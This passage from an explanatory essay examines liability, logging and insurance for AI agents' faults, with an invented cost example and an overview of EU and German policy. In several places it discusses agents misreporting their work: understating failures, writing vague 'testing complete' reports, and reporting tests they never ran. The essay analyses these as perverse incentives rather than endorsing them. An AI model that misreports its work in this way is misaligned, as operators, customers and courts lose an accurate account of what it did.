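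It is less clear whether insurers require logs. In *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (Hurley, 2025), Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, predicts that insurers will want a record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, but her company sells security products for agents. According to the software vendor Aguardic, the AIUC-1 certification standard for agents includes a control for logging model activity. The company that developed the standard also arranges insurance. The specialist insurer Armilla tests models before agreeing to cover them. Such tests can estimate how often an agent misreports its work, but an insurer handling a claim also needs to know what happened in a particular run.

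### Better reports or fewer records

As in the deterrence model, a company can reduce what it pays by leaving less proof as well as by causing less harm.

In this invented example, an operator's agent causes 100 faults a year, each costing someone $10,000. Victims can prove 40% of their claims with full logs but only 10% without them. Better checks would cost $250,000 a year and reduce faults to 20.

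| Operator's choice | Annual cost if missing logs carry no penalty | Annual cost if courts presume a defect when logs are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and change nothing | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Keep logs and add better checks | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Keep no logs and change nothing | $100,000 | $800,000 |

The $800,000 is based on the assumption that victims win 80% of their claims under the presumption. The presumption changes the cheapest option from keeping no logs to having better checks. The EU directive penalises a defendant for withholding a log, but not necessarily for never having kept one.

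Companies do have reasons to keep logs, since engineers need them to find faults and an accurate log can defeat a weak claim. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, told a German parliamentary committee that court-ordered disclosure would encourage defendants to show their evidence early and deter hopeless lawsuits, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). An operator with a reliable agent therefore has a good reason to keep logs, but an operator with an unreliable one could still be better off without them.

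Operators could also keep the logs but choose agents that understate their failures. A final report containing the line "one payments test still fails" could help prove that the retailer knew about the fault, while "testing complete, see output" would be much weaker evidence. A retailer that chose models partly by their effect on its legal bills might come to prefer those that write vaguer reports, and developers would have a reason to supply them.

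Insurance can add to this problem. David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety issue reported internally. He presented this as a way to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement, but it would also give directors a reason to discourage such reports.

US evidence law addresses a similar problem through Rule 407, which generally prevents a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule for agents' admissions would protect candid reports, but it would also deprive customers of some of their best evidence. Charging companies more for hidden faults than for admitted ones seems better to me, because customers could still use the admissions.

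### Proposals for new liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so fault-based claims depend on national law. Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that these claims require complex case-by-case analysis in Malta.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims, and the revised product liability directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like those in the payments dispute.

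Germany's parliament has asked its government to consider a privately financed compensation fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. Both measures would help victims when a defendant can't pay, but the request isn't binding.

A more radical idea is to make agents themselves liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. But an agent could pay only with money someone had given it. If the retailer gave its payments agent $5,000 and the agent alone were liable, the retailer would have capped its own loss at that amount.

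*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. If an agent had a duty not to report tests it hadn't run, a court could find a breach and make the operator pay, as an employer pays for a mechanic's false inspection. The money would still come from the operator, its insurer or the developer. Legislators could get much the same result by making operators liable for their agents' false reports, without deciding whether software can owe a duty.
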